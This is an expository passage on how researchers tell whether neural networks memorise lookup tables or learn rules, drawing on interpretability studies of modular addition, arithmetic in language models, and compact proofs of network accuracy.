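A network may favour some functions over others even before training starts. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied tables that give one output bit for every combination of seven input bits. Such a table has 128 entries and can be filled in 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) ways. If all these ways were equally likely, the entries in the training data would provide no information about the withheld ones, and a network would get half of the withheld entries right on average.

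Networks with random weights produce the simpler of these tables, those whose outputs have a short description, far more often than the complicated ones. If the correct table is simple, a network trained on part of it will therefore tend to fill in the rest correctly. When Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias by changing the scale of the random weights, the networks generalised less well on simple tables.

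The adding network and the storing network compute the same function, so this preference for simple functions cannot favour either one. To conclude that a network trained on the whole table uses the rule, one must also assume that training finds simple functions by finding simple mechanisms. The efficiency account gives a reason to expect this, at least with weight decay and a large enough table.

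### When nearly the whole table is not enough

Some learners fail on withheld entries even after training on more than 90% of the table. In *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, Tupper and Shahriari consider the 676 two-letter words, which are good if the letters are the same and bad otherwise. The training data can include any or all of the 624 words that do not end in Y or Z. The question is whether the learner can then tell that YY is good and YZ is bad.

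Let L(D, *w*) be the score that a learner gives to word *w* after training on D. Let σ be the operation that swaps Y and Z when they come second, so that σ(YY) = YZ, and leaves all other words alone. Many learning algorithms have no built-in reason to treat one letter differently from another. If someone swaps the two letters in both the training data and the test word, the score stays the same:

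L(D, *w*) = L(σ(D), σ(*w*)).

No word in D ends in Y or Z, so the swap leaves the training data unchanged and σ(D) = D. Therefore

L(D, *w*) = L(σ(D), σ(*w*)) = L(D, σ(*w*)).

The learner gives YY and YZ the same score, so it cannot have learned the rule for them. For a network with random starting weights, the result holds on average over many training runs.

Tupper and Shahriari confirmed this with networks trained on the 24 good words from AA to XX and 48 bad words made from the same letters. They repeated each experiment 40 times. When every letter had its own input unit, AA scored close to 1 but YY and ZZ scored only about 0.3, no better than bad words containing Y or Z. When each letter had a random 26-bit code instead, YY and ZZ scored above 0.5, but so did YZ and ZY. Adding layers did not help.

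Tupper and Shahriari's summary is that such learners need "virtually all possible inputs", though more exactly they need words that cover virtually every letter. The sweeps over modular addition withheld pairs at random rather than whole columns of the table, so with a share as large as 60%, every number still appeared in many training pairs.

The same argument applies to addition modulo 5 if one withholds the ten pairs whose second number is 3 or 4. A learner with no built-in difference between 3 and 4 has the same chance of giving any particular answer to (2, 3) as to (2, 4). The correct answers are 0 and 1, so its average accuracy on the two pairs cannot exceed 50%. A network could fail this test and still do well on ten pairs withheld at random.

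The failure depends on the learner as well as the data. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) extends the theorem to a large class of algorithms and ways of encoding letters. *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) found that several standard networks fail to learn such rules in general form, but succeed when they include explicit comparisons between inputs. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) argues that designers can change a network's architecture to exploit the structure of the task.

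Under complete coverage, every letter appears in training and the theorem no longer applies. A network can then learn to classify all 676 words correctly by comparing the two letters or by learning 26 separate facts, one for each letter. The separate facts would not help it classify words that contain a 27th letter.

### What pure memorisation looks like

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained three groups of 20 networks. The first group trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the true labels. The second trained on the same photographs with random labels, and the third on images made of random pixels. The last two groups had no rule to find, so they could fit the training data only by memorising it.

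The 20 networks trained on random labels eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they grew more confident as training went on but increasingly disagreed with one another. Across different random starts, a given new image was equally likely to be assigned to any of the ten classes. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images too.

Disagreement of this kind could help identify networks that store their answers, but only on inputs outside the training set. If the training set contains every possible input, researchers would again have to withhold entries and train new networks.

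Another experiment could shuffle the answers in the table modulo 113, train a large enough network on the whole shuffled table and compare the size of its weights with those of a network trained on the real table. The results of Varma and colleagues suggest that the shuffled table would usually require larger weights. But the weights of memorising networks varied widely from run to run, and in extreme cases these networks were more efficient than those that used the rule. The comparison would therefore need many runs, and it could not show whether one particular network had learned the rule or a lookup table.

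Even a network trained on random labels, which it can only memorise, may not work like a lookup table. Attri and Guth found that such networks needed fewer passes through the training set when it contained more images. Reaching 95% accuracy on *n* images took about 34.7 + *b*/*n* passes, with *b* around 75,000, or about 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for the full 50,000. If a network stored each image independently, they argue, the number of passes would not depend on how many other images were in the set.

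Attri and Guth conclude that the network does not learn the labels entirely independently. Their formula also has a less surprising interpretation. Multiplying it by *n* gives the total number of image presentations during training, 34.7*n* + 75,000. The network may therefore need a fixed 75,000 presentations to get started, plus 34.7 for each image in the training set. The value of *b* was almost the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, which fits a start-up requirement that depends little on what the network is learning. But the number of passes for random labels also fell when Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the size of the training set, so a fixed start-up requirement may not be the whole explanation.

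A system can also generalise when it contains nothing but tables. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, built networks in which every unit is a small lookup table. Each unit reads a few bits from the layer before it and, for every pattern those bits can form, stores the most common label among the training examples with that pattern. Training consists only of filling in these tables. On tasks such as classifying handwritten digits, the networks did well above chance on new images, and they could also memorise random data.

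They can do this because each table reads only a small part of the input. A unit that reads eight bits has 256 entries, so with 60,000 training images, an average of 234 images share each entry. A new image usually produces patterns that many training images also produced, and the units combine what they stored for those patterns. A single table with one entry per training image would have no entry for a new image. Every unit in Chatterjee's networks is a lookup table, but the whole network is not a lookup table in the sense that the storing network for addition modulo 5 is, because the label of one training image helps determine the answers for others.

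## Reading the computation inside a network

To learn what a network trained on every input computes, researchers have to analyze its weights, because withholding part of the table only tells them about a network trained on the rest. They have gone furthest with addition modulo 113, where the best-known account comes from Nanda and colleagues. They trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. It has an attention layer, which brings together information about the two numbers, followed by a layer of 512 hidden units.

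### Adding by turning around a circle

Each number on a 113-hour clock stands for a turn of the hand, and adding two numbers means making one turn after the other. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds this way on several clocks at once. Each clock has its own frequency *k*, which sets how far the hand moves for each unit. The number *a* corresponds to the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network works with the sines and cosines of these angles.

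It first converts the two numbers into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Next it combines them by two standard identities:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

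Finally, the network adds the scores from all its frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total. It never subtracts 113, because adding a full turn to an angle leaves its sine and cosine unchanged.

A clock with five hours shows the method at a size that one can check by hand. Each hour is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The first identity gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is the position of 2. The scores for the five answers are:

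| Answer | Angle between the answer and 144° | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.81 |

One clock is enough to identify the right answer, but with 113 hours the positions are only about 3° apart. The right answer scores 1 and the two nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so a little noise could reverse the order. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 70 + 60, which is 17 modulo 113, the right answer scores 5 if the five frequencies count equally. Its neighbours 16 and 18 score −1.97, because they are far from 17 on most of the clocks. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, at 2.59.

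### What happens when the frequencies are removed

The first hint was in the weights, where the network's internal codes for the 113 numbers contain noticeable waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later layers make significant use of five. For 433 of the 512 middle units, a single-frequency formula accounts for more than 85% of the variation in their activity. A weighted sum of the cosine scores above accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

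A formula can fit a network's activity without describing its cause, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. They measured the error that training reduces, which is close to 0 when the network assigns a probability near 1 to the correct answer.

| Change to the network | Error on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
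| Keep only the ten directions of middle-layer activity that carry their sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than one that gives all 113 answers equal probability, which would have an error of 4.73. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the error considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

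These results show that the network depends on the five frequencies, but they are not all equally strong evidence against a lookup table. Filtering the output scores uses only the scores for every pair, so two networks with identical scores give identical results, however they compute them. Someone could build a lookup table as a network with one middle unit per pair, whose output weights are the scores that the cosine formula gives for that pair. This network would also fail without the five frequencies and work with them alone, and the test on the ten directions would not identify it as a lookup table either.

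The strongest evidence that the network does not store each answer separately is the behavior of its individual middle units. There are 512 of them for 12,769 pairs, and most respond in regular waves across the whole table. A unit that stored one answer would respond only to its own pair. The interventions show that the network relies on these units.

### Following the change without held-out pairs

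Accuracy on a complete table can't show when a network moves from stored answers to the rule, which was a problem in the earlier training experiments. Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to follow this change on training pairs alone. They removed those frequencies from the network's scores and measured how much the error on the training pairs rose. Stored answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should barely affect them, but the rotation method should fail.

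For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the error without the key frequencies fell along with the ordinary training error, so the network was fitting the pairs without using those frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the error without them rose while the ordinary training error stayed flat. The network was coming to depend on the rotation method, but it still failed on withheld pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed most of the remaining stored answers.

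A researcher could make the same measurement on a network trained on the entire table, but would need to know which frequencies matter. Nanda and colleagues learned that from the finished network. Once someone has identified a method, the measurement can show when the network came to rely mainly on it, but it can't reveal an unfamiliar method.

Among networks trained on every possible input, the closest case is the one that He and colleagues trained to add modulo 23. In their account, the middle units combine waves of different frequencies in a kind of majority vote. Early in training, each unit contains several frequencies, and one comes to dominate. This depends on how strong each frequency is in the random starting weights and how well its input and output waves line up.

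### The Clock and the Pizza

A network that doesn't store its answers may add in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two methods that both place the numbers on a circle. They call the method described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock. It adds the two numbers' angles, which requires multiplying their sines and cosines. A transformer's attention layer can do this multiplication, but when Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to treat all positions alike, the network learned a method that doesn't need it.

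In the method called the Pizza, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle, which usually lies inside it. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The midpoints of these two pairs lie on the same straight line through the centre, on opposite sides of the centre and at different distances from it. Every possible answer has such a line, and the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza. The network finds the answer by working out which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

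The two methods give an answer *c* different scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. This distance depends on the difference between the two numbers, not on their sum.

| Pair on a 12-hour clock | Answer | Clock score of the answer | Pizza score of the answer |
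|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. A network with a single Pizza circle therefore cannot distinguish the two pairs. With several circles at different frequencies, a pair that is opposite on one circle will usually be closer together on another.

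Zhong and colleagues tested this by leaving a network only one of its circles. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors were concentrated at the differences between the two numbers where the formula predicts a weak score. With three circles it reached 91.4%. The error pattern is good evidence because the formula predicts it, whereas a scattered set of stored answers would give no reason for errors to depend on the difference between the numbers. On each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula.

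The method a network learned depended on its design. Strong attention favoured the Clock, while weak attention or more units per layer favoured the Pizza. Some networks seemed to combine the two, and many used neither. Among networks that got every test pair right, only 34% of those with one layer placed the numbers on clean circles, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work, so we know much less about how those networks add.

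### One algorithm or several?

Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both as versions of one procedure that narrows down the answer by elimination. They compare it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

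This works because 91 is 7 times 13. Since 113 is prime, the networks use looser groups. At a given frequency, a unit is active for the answers whose angles are near a certain direction. Units at another frequency are active for a different group, and the right answer is the one that all of them support.

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies this takes. In their simplified model, with *n* possible answers and *m* frequencies chosen at random, the right answer beats every rival by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ if

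*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For *n* = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, six frequencies are enough. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough, although the table has a hundred times as many entries. When the researchers counted frequencies in trained networks of many sizes, the number grew logarithmically, as the formula predicts. A network that stored each pair separately would have to grow with the table.

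Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". If a network used the Clock, all pairs with the same sum would arrive at the same point on the rim of the circle. The researchers examined the inputs to the middle units in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed Clock network, the pairs filled a disc, as they did in the Pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable by this measure.

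The measurements of Zhong and colleagues do separate their two example networks. In the Pizza network, most of the variation in the right answer's score depended on the difference between the two numbers, while in the other network little of it did. Zhong and colleagues measured the output and the other team measured the input to the middle units, so both results could be right. The networks may begin in the same way and diverge later, and whether that makes them one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the definition of "algorithm" includes. The newer papers also cover only modular addition, and their proofs assume that each unit in the first layer responds to a sum of two waves, one for each number.

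McCracken and colleagues support that assumption with measurements, but it conflicts with one detail in the account of Nanda and colleagues, who described the units with products of waves. Their formula fitted well and their interventions worked, yet they may have been wrong about how the network carries out the multiplication. An explanation can therefore rule out a lookup table and still be wrong about some steps of the rule.

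All these methods contain a small table. The network learns the position of each of the 113 numbers on its circles separately, much as Levesque's Book B stores the sums of single digits, and it uses a rule to combine those positions.

### What a stored table looks like inside

Google DeepMind's interpretability team considered what a researcher would find inside a network that has stored its answers. The question came up in its "Fact Finding" series of posts, after the team tried to explain how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team narrowed the process down to five layers with about 50,000 units, which could reliably supply the sport when given the name of any of 1,500 athletes. But it could not explain how the layers did this.

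In the fourth post, the researchers argue that there may have been little to explain. They call a task pure memorisation if knowing some of the answers doesn't help predict the others, except by showing which answers are common. They distinguish microfeatures, such as "is LeBron James", which apply to one example or a few closely related ones, from macrofeatures, such as "has the first name George", which many examples share. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature available to the network helps with the answer, because otherwise the network could use it to make good guesses about new cases.

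The intermediate steps of the computation therefore have no useful description in general terms. It is always possible to describe them exactly by listing each unit's output for each input, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and saying that the network adds up many such lists, but this amounts to writing out a lookup table for every unit.

The researchers point out that the same description fits any network with a finite set of inputs, including one that follows a rule. In the network for addition modulo 113, each of the 512 units has a value for each of the 12,769 input pairs, so every unit can be written as a table. Most of those units can also be described more briefly as a wave. Since a table can be written in either case, the test is whether there is a shorter description that also predicts the effects of interventions.

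Finding such a description is evidence for a rule, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence for a lookup table, because the rule may be unfamiliar, as the Pizza algorithm was before 2023. The argument also concerns tasks rather than networks. Addition modulo 113 is not a pure memorisation task, but a network could still store every answer.

A network can also store a table without a separate unit for each entry, unlike the storing network for addition modulo 5. Suppose a network has four middle units and six possible labels, and each label is assigned a different pair of units. For each input, the input weights activate only the two units outside the correct label's pair. Each active unit lowers the score of every label whose pair includes it. The correct label keeps a score of 0, and every other label's score falls below 0 because its pair includes at least one active unit.

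The labels can be arbitrary, provided that suitable input weights exist, but each unit helps store many of them. If one unit stops working, the network can no longer single out the right label from several for half of the six, and many unrelated answers fail together. Larger hand-built networks on this principle can store random labels for thousands of pairs, and the number they store at 90% accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Trained networks of the same design store about ten times as many. Researchers do not yet know how, so they lack a reliable picture of a stored table to compare other networks with.

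Many real tasks combine a rule with memorisation. To form English plurals, a network can add "s" in most cases but has to memorise "children". Researchers at Google DeepMind call this memorisation with rules of thumb, and expect the rule to be visible inside the network but the exceptions to remain opaque. Even recalling which sport an athlete plays is not pure memorisation, since the last part of a name hints at the sport.

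### Addition in language models

There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100, and a large language model's training data may include most of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. The other contains a feature (a recurring pattern of activity) that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the first path correctly narrows the sum to a range of ten, only 95 fits both.

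The path for the last digits is a small lookup table. It needs at most 100 entries for the 10,000 sums, because sums with the same pair of last digits, such as 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and 86 + 9, share an entry. The model as a whole neither stores each sum separately nor follows the method taught in school. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, so asking a model for its procedure can't replace examining its computation.

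*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined other language models and found a less orderly mechanism. Some units respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or a number that leaves a certain remainder when divided by another. Each unit slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer scores highest because many units raise its score. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a robust algorithm nor a list of memorised sums.

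In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined some of the same models, including GPT-J, and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a model represents each number on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, the model uses a version of the Clock to combine their helices into one for the sum.

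These accounts agree more than their titles suggest. A circle that repeats every 10 encodes a number's last digit, and the straight line encodes its rough size. Anthropic's researchers found the same two quantities in their model. A unit that responds to numbers with a certain remainder could be both one of Nikankin's heuristics and part of a wave. The elimination procedure that McCracken and colleagues describe works in broadly the same way, since it applies several loose conditions and only one answer meets them all.

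The two accounts conflict over whether the model's parts form a single procedure. If they do, one description should cover all the sums and explain the model's errors. If the parts are a loose collection of heuristics, the model should fail on sums where too few of them apply. Removing units and checking which sums the model gets worse at doesn't easily settle this, because both accounts predict that a unit matters most for the sums it responds to.

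In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorisation from reasoning without first identifying any circuit. They sorted the components of a model's weights by how sharply the model's average error rises when each component changes slightly. A component used for many inputs should have a large effect on the average, while one used for a single memorised passage should hardly affect it. When they removed the components with little effect, the models largely lost the ability to recite memorised text but mostly kept their logical reasoning.

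Arithmetic and factual recall also got worse. This shows that arithmetic depends on narrowly used weights, which could hold either a stored table or a rule. Anthropic's table of last digits would fit the view that language models memorise their sums, but the method can't confirm it, because it measures how widely a model uses a component across ordinary text. Very little text involves addition, so a precise trigonometric circuit used only for sums would also look specialised.

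### When the analyst's tool does the adding

The methods in this section can also find a rule in a network that has none. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* tests this with the partial lookup table for addition modulo 113 mentioned at the start. The table gets less than 1% of the 8,939 missing pairs right, which is what guessing would achieve. When the researchers apply a filter that keeps only the frequencies associated with addition, the table gets all the missing pairs right. The same happens with all five random choices of which pairs to store.

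The reason is that keeping all of these frequencies, along with the constant part of the output, is mathematically the same as taking an average:

filtered output for (*a*, *b*) = the average of the outputs for (*a* + *t*, *b* − *t*) over all 113 values of *t*

Every pair in the average has the same sum as (*a*, *b*). For each sum, the table stores the right answer for about 34 of the 113 pairs and gives only zeros for the rest. The averaged score is therefore about 0.3 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. The filter, then, does the addition that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

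Keeping only a few frequencies is no more reliable as a test for the rotation method, because a lookup table can pass it too. After the researchers adjusted the table's stored values for how many times each answer appeared, keeping the constant part and any one of the 56 frequencies was enough for a perfect score.

This can mislead people who study real networks. Early in training, one network in the same paper got only 0.30% of the withheld pairs right, yet its filtered score over the whole table was 95.14%. A researcher who trusted the filter would have concluded that the network had already learned to add.

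Removing frequencies is a better test than keeping them. When the researchers removed the addition frequencies from the lookup table, it still got all its stored pairs right, which make up 30% of the whole table, while trained networks fell almost to chance. The researchers also tried a stricter average that uses only pairs missing from training and excludes the pair being tested. On this test the lookup table outputs zeros, while trained networks that still worked well scored between 98% and 100%. But the researchers themselves sort the pairs by their sums, so this result shows only that the networks' outputs for unseen pairs carry information about the sum, not how the networks computed it.

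When training covers every input, there are no unseen pairs, so the stricter average isn't available. A lookup table that holds all 12,769 answers passes the ordinary filter, because its outputs already depend only on the sum and averaging leaves them unchanged. It also gets every answer right when only one frequency is kept, whichever one that is. Removing the five key frequencies would distinguish the table from the network of Nanda and colleagues, since the table still gets every answer right with the remaining 51. But this test can't distinguish the network from a table that stores the scores of the cosine formula.

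A researcher who believes that a network trained on the whole table has learned to add can build both kinds of storing network and analyze them in the same way. Any result they share with the trained network is not evidence of a rule. The waves in the individual middle units would still count as evidence, because neither storing network has them.

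## Proofs and checks over the whole input space

The simplest way to prove that a network is correct on every input is to run it on every input. For addition modulo 5, this takes 25 runs, and the result doesn't depend on sampling or on a theory of how the network works. A network that stores the 25 answers and a network that does the addition would both pass, so this proof can't show whether a network has learned a lookup table or the rule.

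Someone who knows a network's mechanism can often prove the same result with less work. The amount of work saved may depend on whether the mechanism is a table or a rule, and the two hand-built networks are small enough that the steps can be counted.

### Counting the steps

A proof's length is measured here by counting one step each time it uses a connection or tries a case. The storing network has 75 connections, two into each of its 25 middle units and one out of each, so running it on all 25 pairs takes 1,875 steps. A person who knows the design can instead check that each middle unit is wired to its own pair and stores the right answer, which takes 75 steps, one per connection.

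The adding network has 15 connections, so running it on every pair takes 375 steps. A shorter proof first checks that the input weight for each number equals that number, which means the network computes the ordinary sum. It then tests the rest of the network on the nine possible sums, from 0 to 8. This proof takes 24 steps, 15 for the connections and nine for the sums.

| Proof | Storing network | Adding network |
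|---|---|---|
| Modulo 5, running every pair | 1,875 | 375 |
| Modulo 5, using the design | 75 | 24 |
| Modulo 113, running every pair | 489,142,083 | 2,949,639 |
| Modulo 113, using the design | 38,307 | 456 |

Both networks have a compact proof, meaning a proof about accuracy that is much shorter than running the network on every input. Finding one therefore doesn't rule out a lookup table. But the proof grows faster with *n* for the storing network. For addition modulo *n*, it takes 3*n*² steps, compared with 4*n* + 4 for the adding network.

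Any proof that a network is always right must look at all *n*² answers if the network stores each one separately. If the proof skipped an answer, it would still go through after someone made that answer wrong, and its conclusion would then be false. So a proof of a few hundred steps that a network gets all 12,769 pairs modulo 113 right would show that the network doesn't store each answer separately.

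### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for short proofs that guarantee a trained network's accuracy. They propose using a proof's length, together with the accuracy it guarantees, to measure how well a researcher understands the network's mechanism.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Training used 384,000 random ones, less than 2.5% of the total, but the researchers could still test the networks on every possible input afterwards. On average, the networks got 99.92% right.

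The weights showed that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets relative to the others by about 3.4. For the list 47, 42, 45, 43, the largest number gets about 91% of the attention, and the network outputs 47.

This knowledge lets a proof cover many lists at once. Attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them would alone. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this for this type of network. The network must be right on 47, 42, 45, 43 if it is right on the simpler lists that keep the same largest and last numbers and use only one other value from the list, such as 47, 42, 42, 43 and 47, 45, 45, 43. The proof also assumes the worst order for the first three numbers.

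The largest number, the last number, one smaller number and its number of copies then define a case. That makes 178,816 cases instead of 16.8 million lists. The researchers call this the cubic proof, because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Their sub-cubic proofs are shorter because they assume the worst case for the smaller numbers instead of checking each one, which leaves about 6,300 cases. However, they count a list as wrong if its second-largest number is too close to the largest.

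The saving in arithmetic is greater than these counts suggest, because the proofs compute parts of the network once and reuse them. Gross and colleagues ran 102 proof strategies on all 151 networks. Four of them give an idea of the range:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.07 billion |
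| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2.1 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column shows what the researchers call unexplained dimensionality, rounded to a power of two. It counts the numbers that a proof takes from the network without explaining them. Running the network on every list treats it as a black box that gives 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or 1.07 billion unexplained numbers, which form a complete lookup table of the network's scores. The cubic proof replaces this table with five small ones that have 12,800 entries in total.

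The advantage grows with longer lists. For twenty numbers, running the network on every list would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes, guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average, and still has only about 16,000 unexplained dimensions.

These networks could not have stored every answer. Each has 8,320 weights, which hold at most 266,000 bits at 32 bits per weight, while an arbitrary table for this task takes about 100 million bits. Proof length would be more informative for a network large enough to store the table, such as a typical network for addition modulo 113. Gross and colleagues planned to study modular addition next. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use the proof method and presents the method as a way to grade any proposed explanation of a mechanism. The researcher turns the explanation into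 a program that computes a guaranteed accuracy, and a better explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy with less computation.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the network's success. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes assuming that there is no further structure until someone points it out, just as people treat the digits of π as random. The resulting estimate could change if someone finds more structure, so it is not a guarantee.

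ARC scores such explanations in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, takes 1 bit. That leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107.

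The bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half. Checking this takes 22 more bits, one for each of the 15 matching pairs of inputs and seven matching pairs of gates. Since "X or not X" is always true, no surprise remains, and the total falls to 23 bits.

The same accounting applies to addition modulo 113. Suppose we explain the storing network by listing its 12,769 stored answers and observing that each is right. Each entry then counts as a coincidence with a 1 in 113 chance, and the total is about 87,000 bits, which is no better than having no explanation. Explaining the adding network takes about 1,500 bits for its 226 input weights, plus a little for the rest. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation when no other has a lower total.

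In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* tried the method on tiny trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The inputs can be any real numbers, so nobody can test them all. One network has 10 weights, reads two numbers and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists. ARC divided its inputs into six regions where the output follows a simple linear formula, and explained the error rate with about 40 bits of surprise. ARC considers a network fully understood when the surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation that training used to select the network, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

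ARC also claims to understand a network with 32 weights more or less fully, but it has not managed this for one with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out roughly what five of that network's 16 hidden units compute, such as the largest number so far, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

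ARC has done better with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the researchers could estimate the average output of wide networks with random weights from the weights alone, more accurately than by running the network on a sample of inputs.

### When nobody knows a short proof

The network with 432 weights cannot be a lookup table, because it has an unlimited number of possible inputs. Yet nobody has a short explanation of its accuracy. The lack of a short explanation is therefore weak evidence that a network has stored its answers, even when competent people have looked for one.

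Two of the strategies that Gross and colleagues applied to the same networks take about 2.1 million operations each. Both simplify the path by which the last number affects the output without passing through attention, and they differ only in how they bound the leftover error. One guarantees 63.3% accuracy and the other 0.0003%. A researcher who knew only the weaker strategy might have concluded that the networks had no structure to explain.

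Even the cubic proof gives no guarantee for nearly 800,000 lists, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average. Each time the proof simplifies a network, it must assume that the resulting errors combine in the worst possible way, and these assumptions add up quickly. When the researchers simplified several of the network's weight tables separately instead of their product, the guarantee became worthless. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely. So a poor guarantee may mean that the account of the mechanism is wrong, or only that the network carries out the rule untidily.

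ARC has conjectured, roughly, that when a network has a property too striking to be a coincidence, some explanation exists that a computer can check efficiently. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of networks with random weights for studying this idea. Even if the conjecture is true, people may not be able to find the explanation.

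A short enough proof of perfect accuracy therefore rules out that the network stores its answers separately, but a long proof does not settle the question. Showing that a network does store its answers separately would take a revision test like Davies's.

### ACAS Xu between the grid points

Most proofs about networks in engineering show that a network's outputs meet some requirement over a whole region of inputs, and don't address the mechanism that produces those outputs. The networks for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became a common test for such proof methods, and their specification is an explicit table.

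That table holds 600 million numbers, five scores for each of 120 million encounters, and takes up more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues trained a single network to reproduce it, with about 600,000 weights that take up 2.4 megabytes. But the network was 50 times slower than the table, so they divided the work among 45 smaller networks of about 11,000 weights each.

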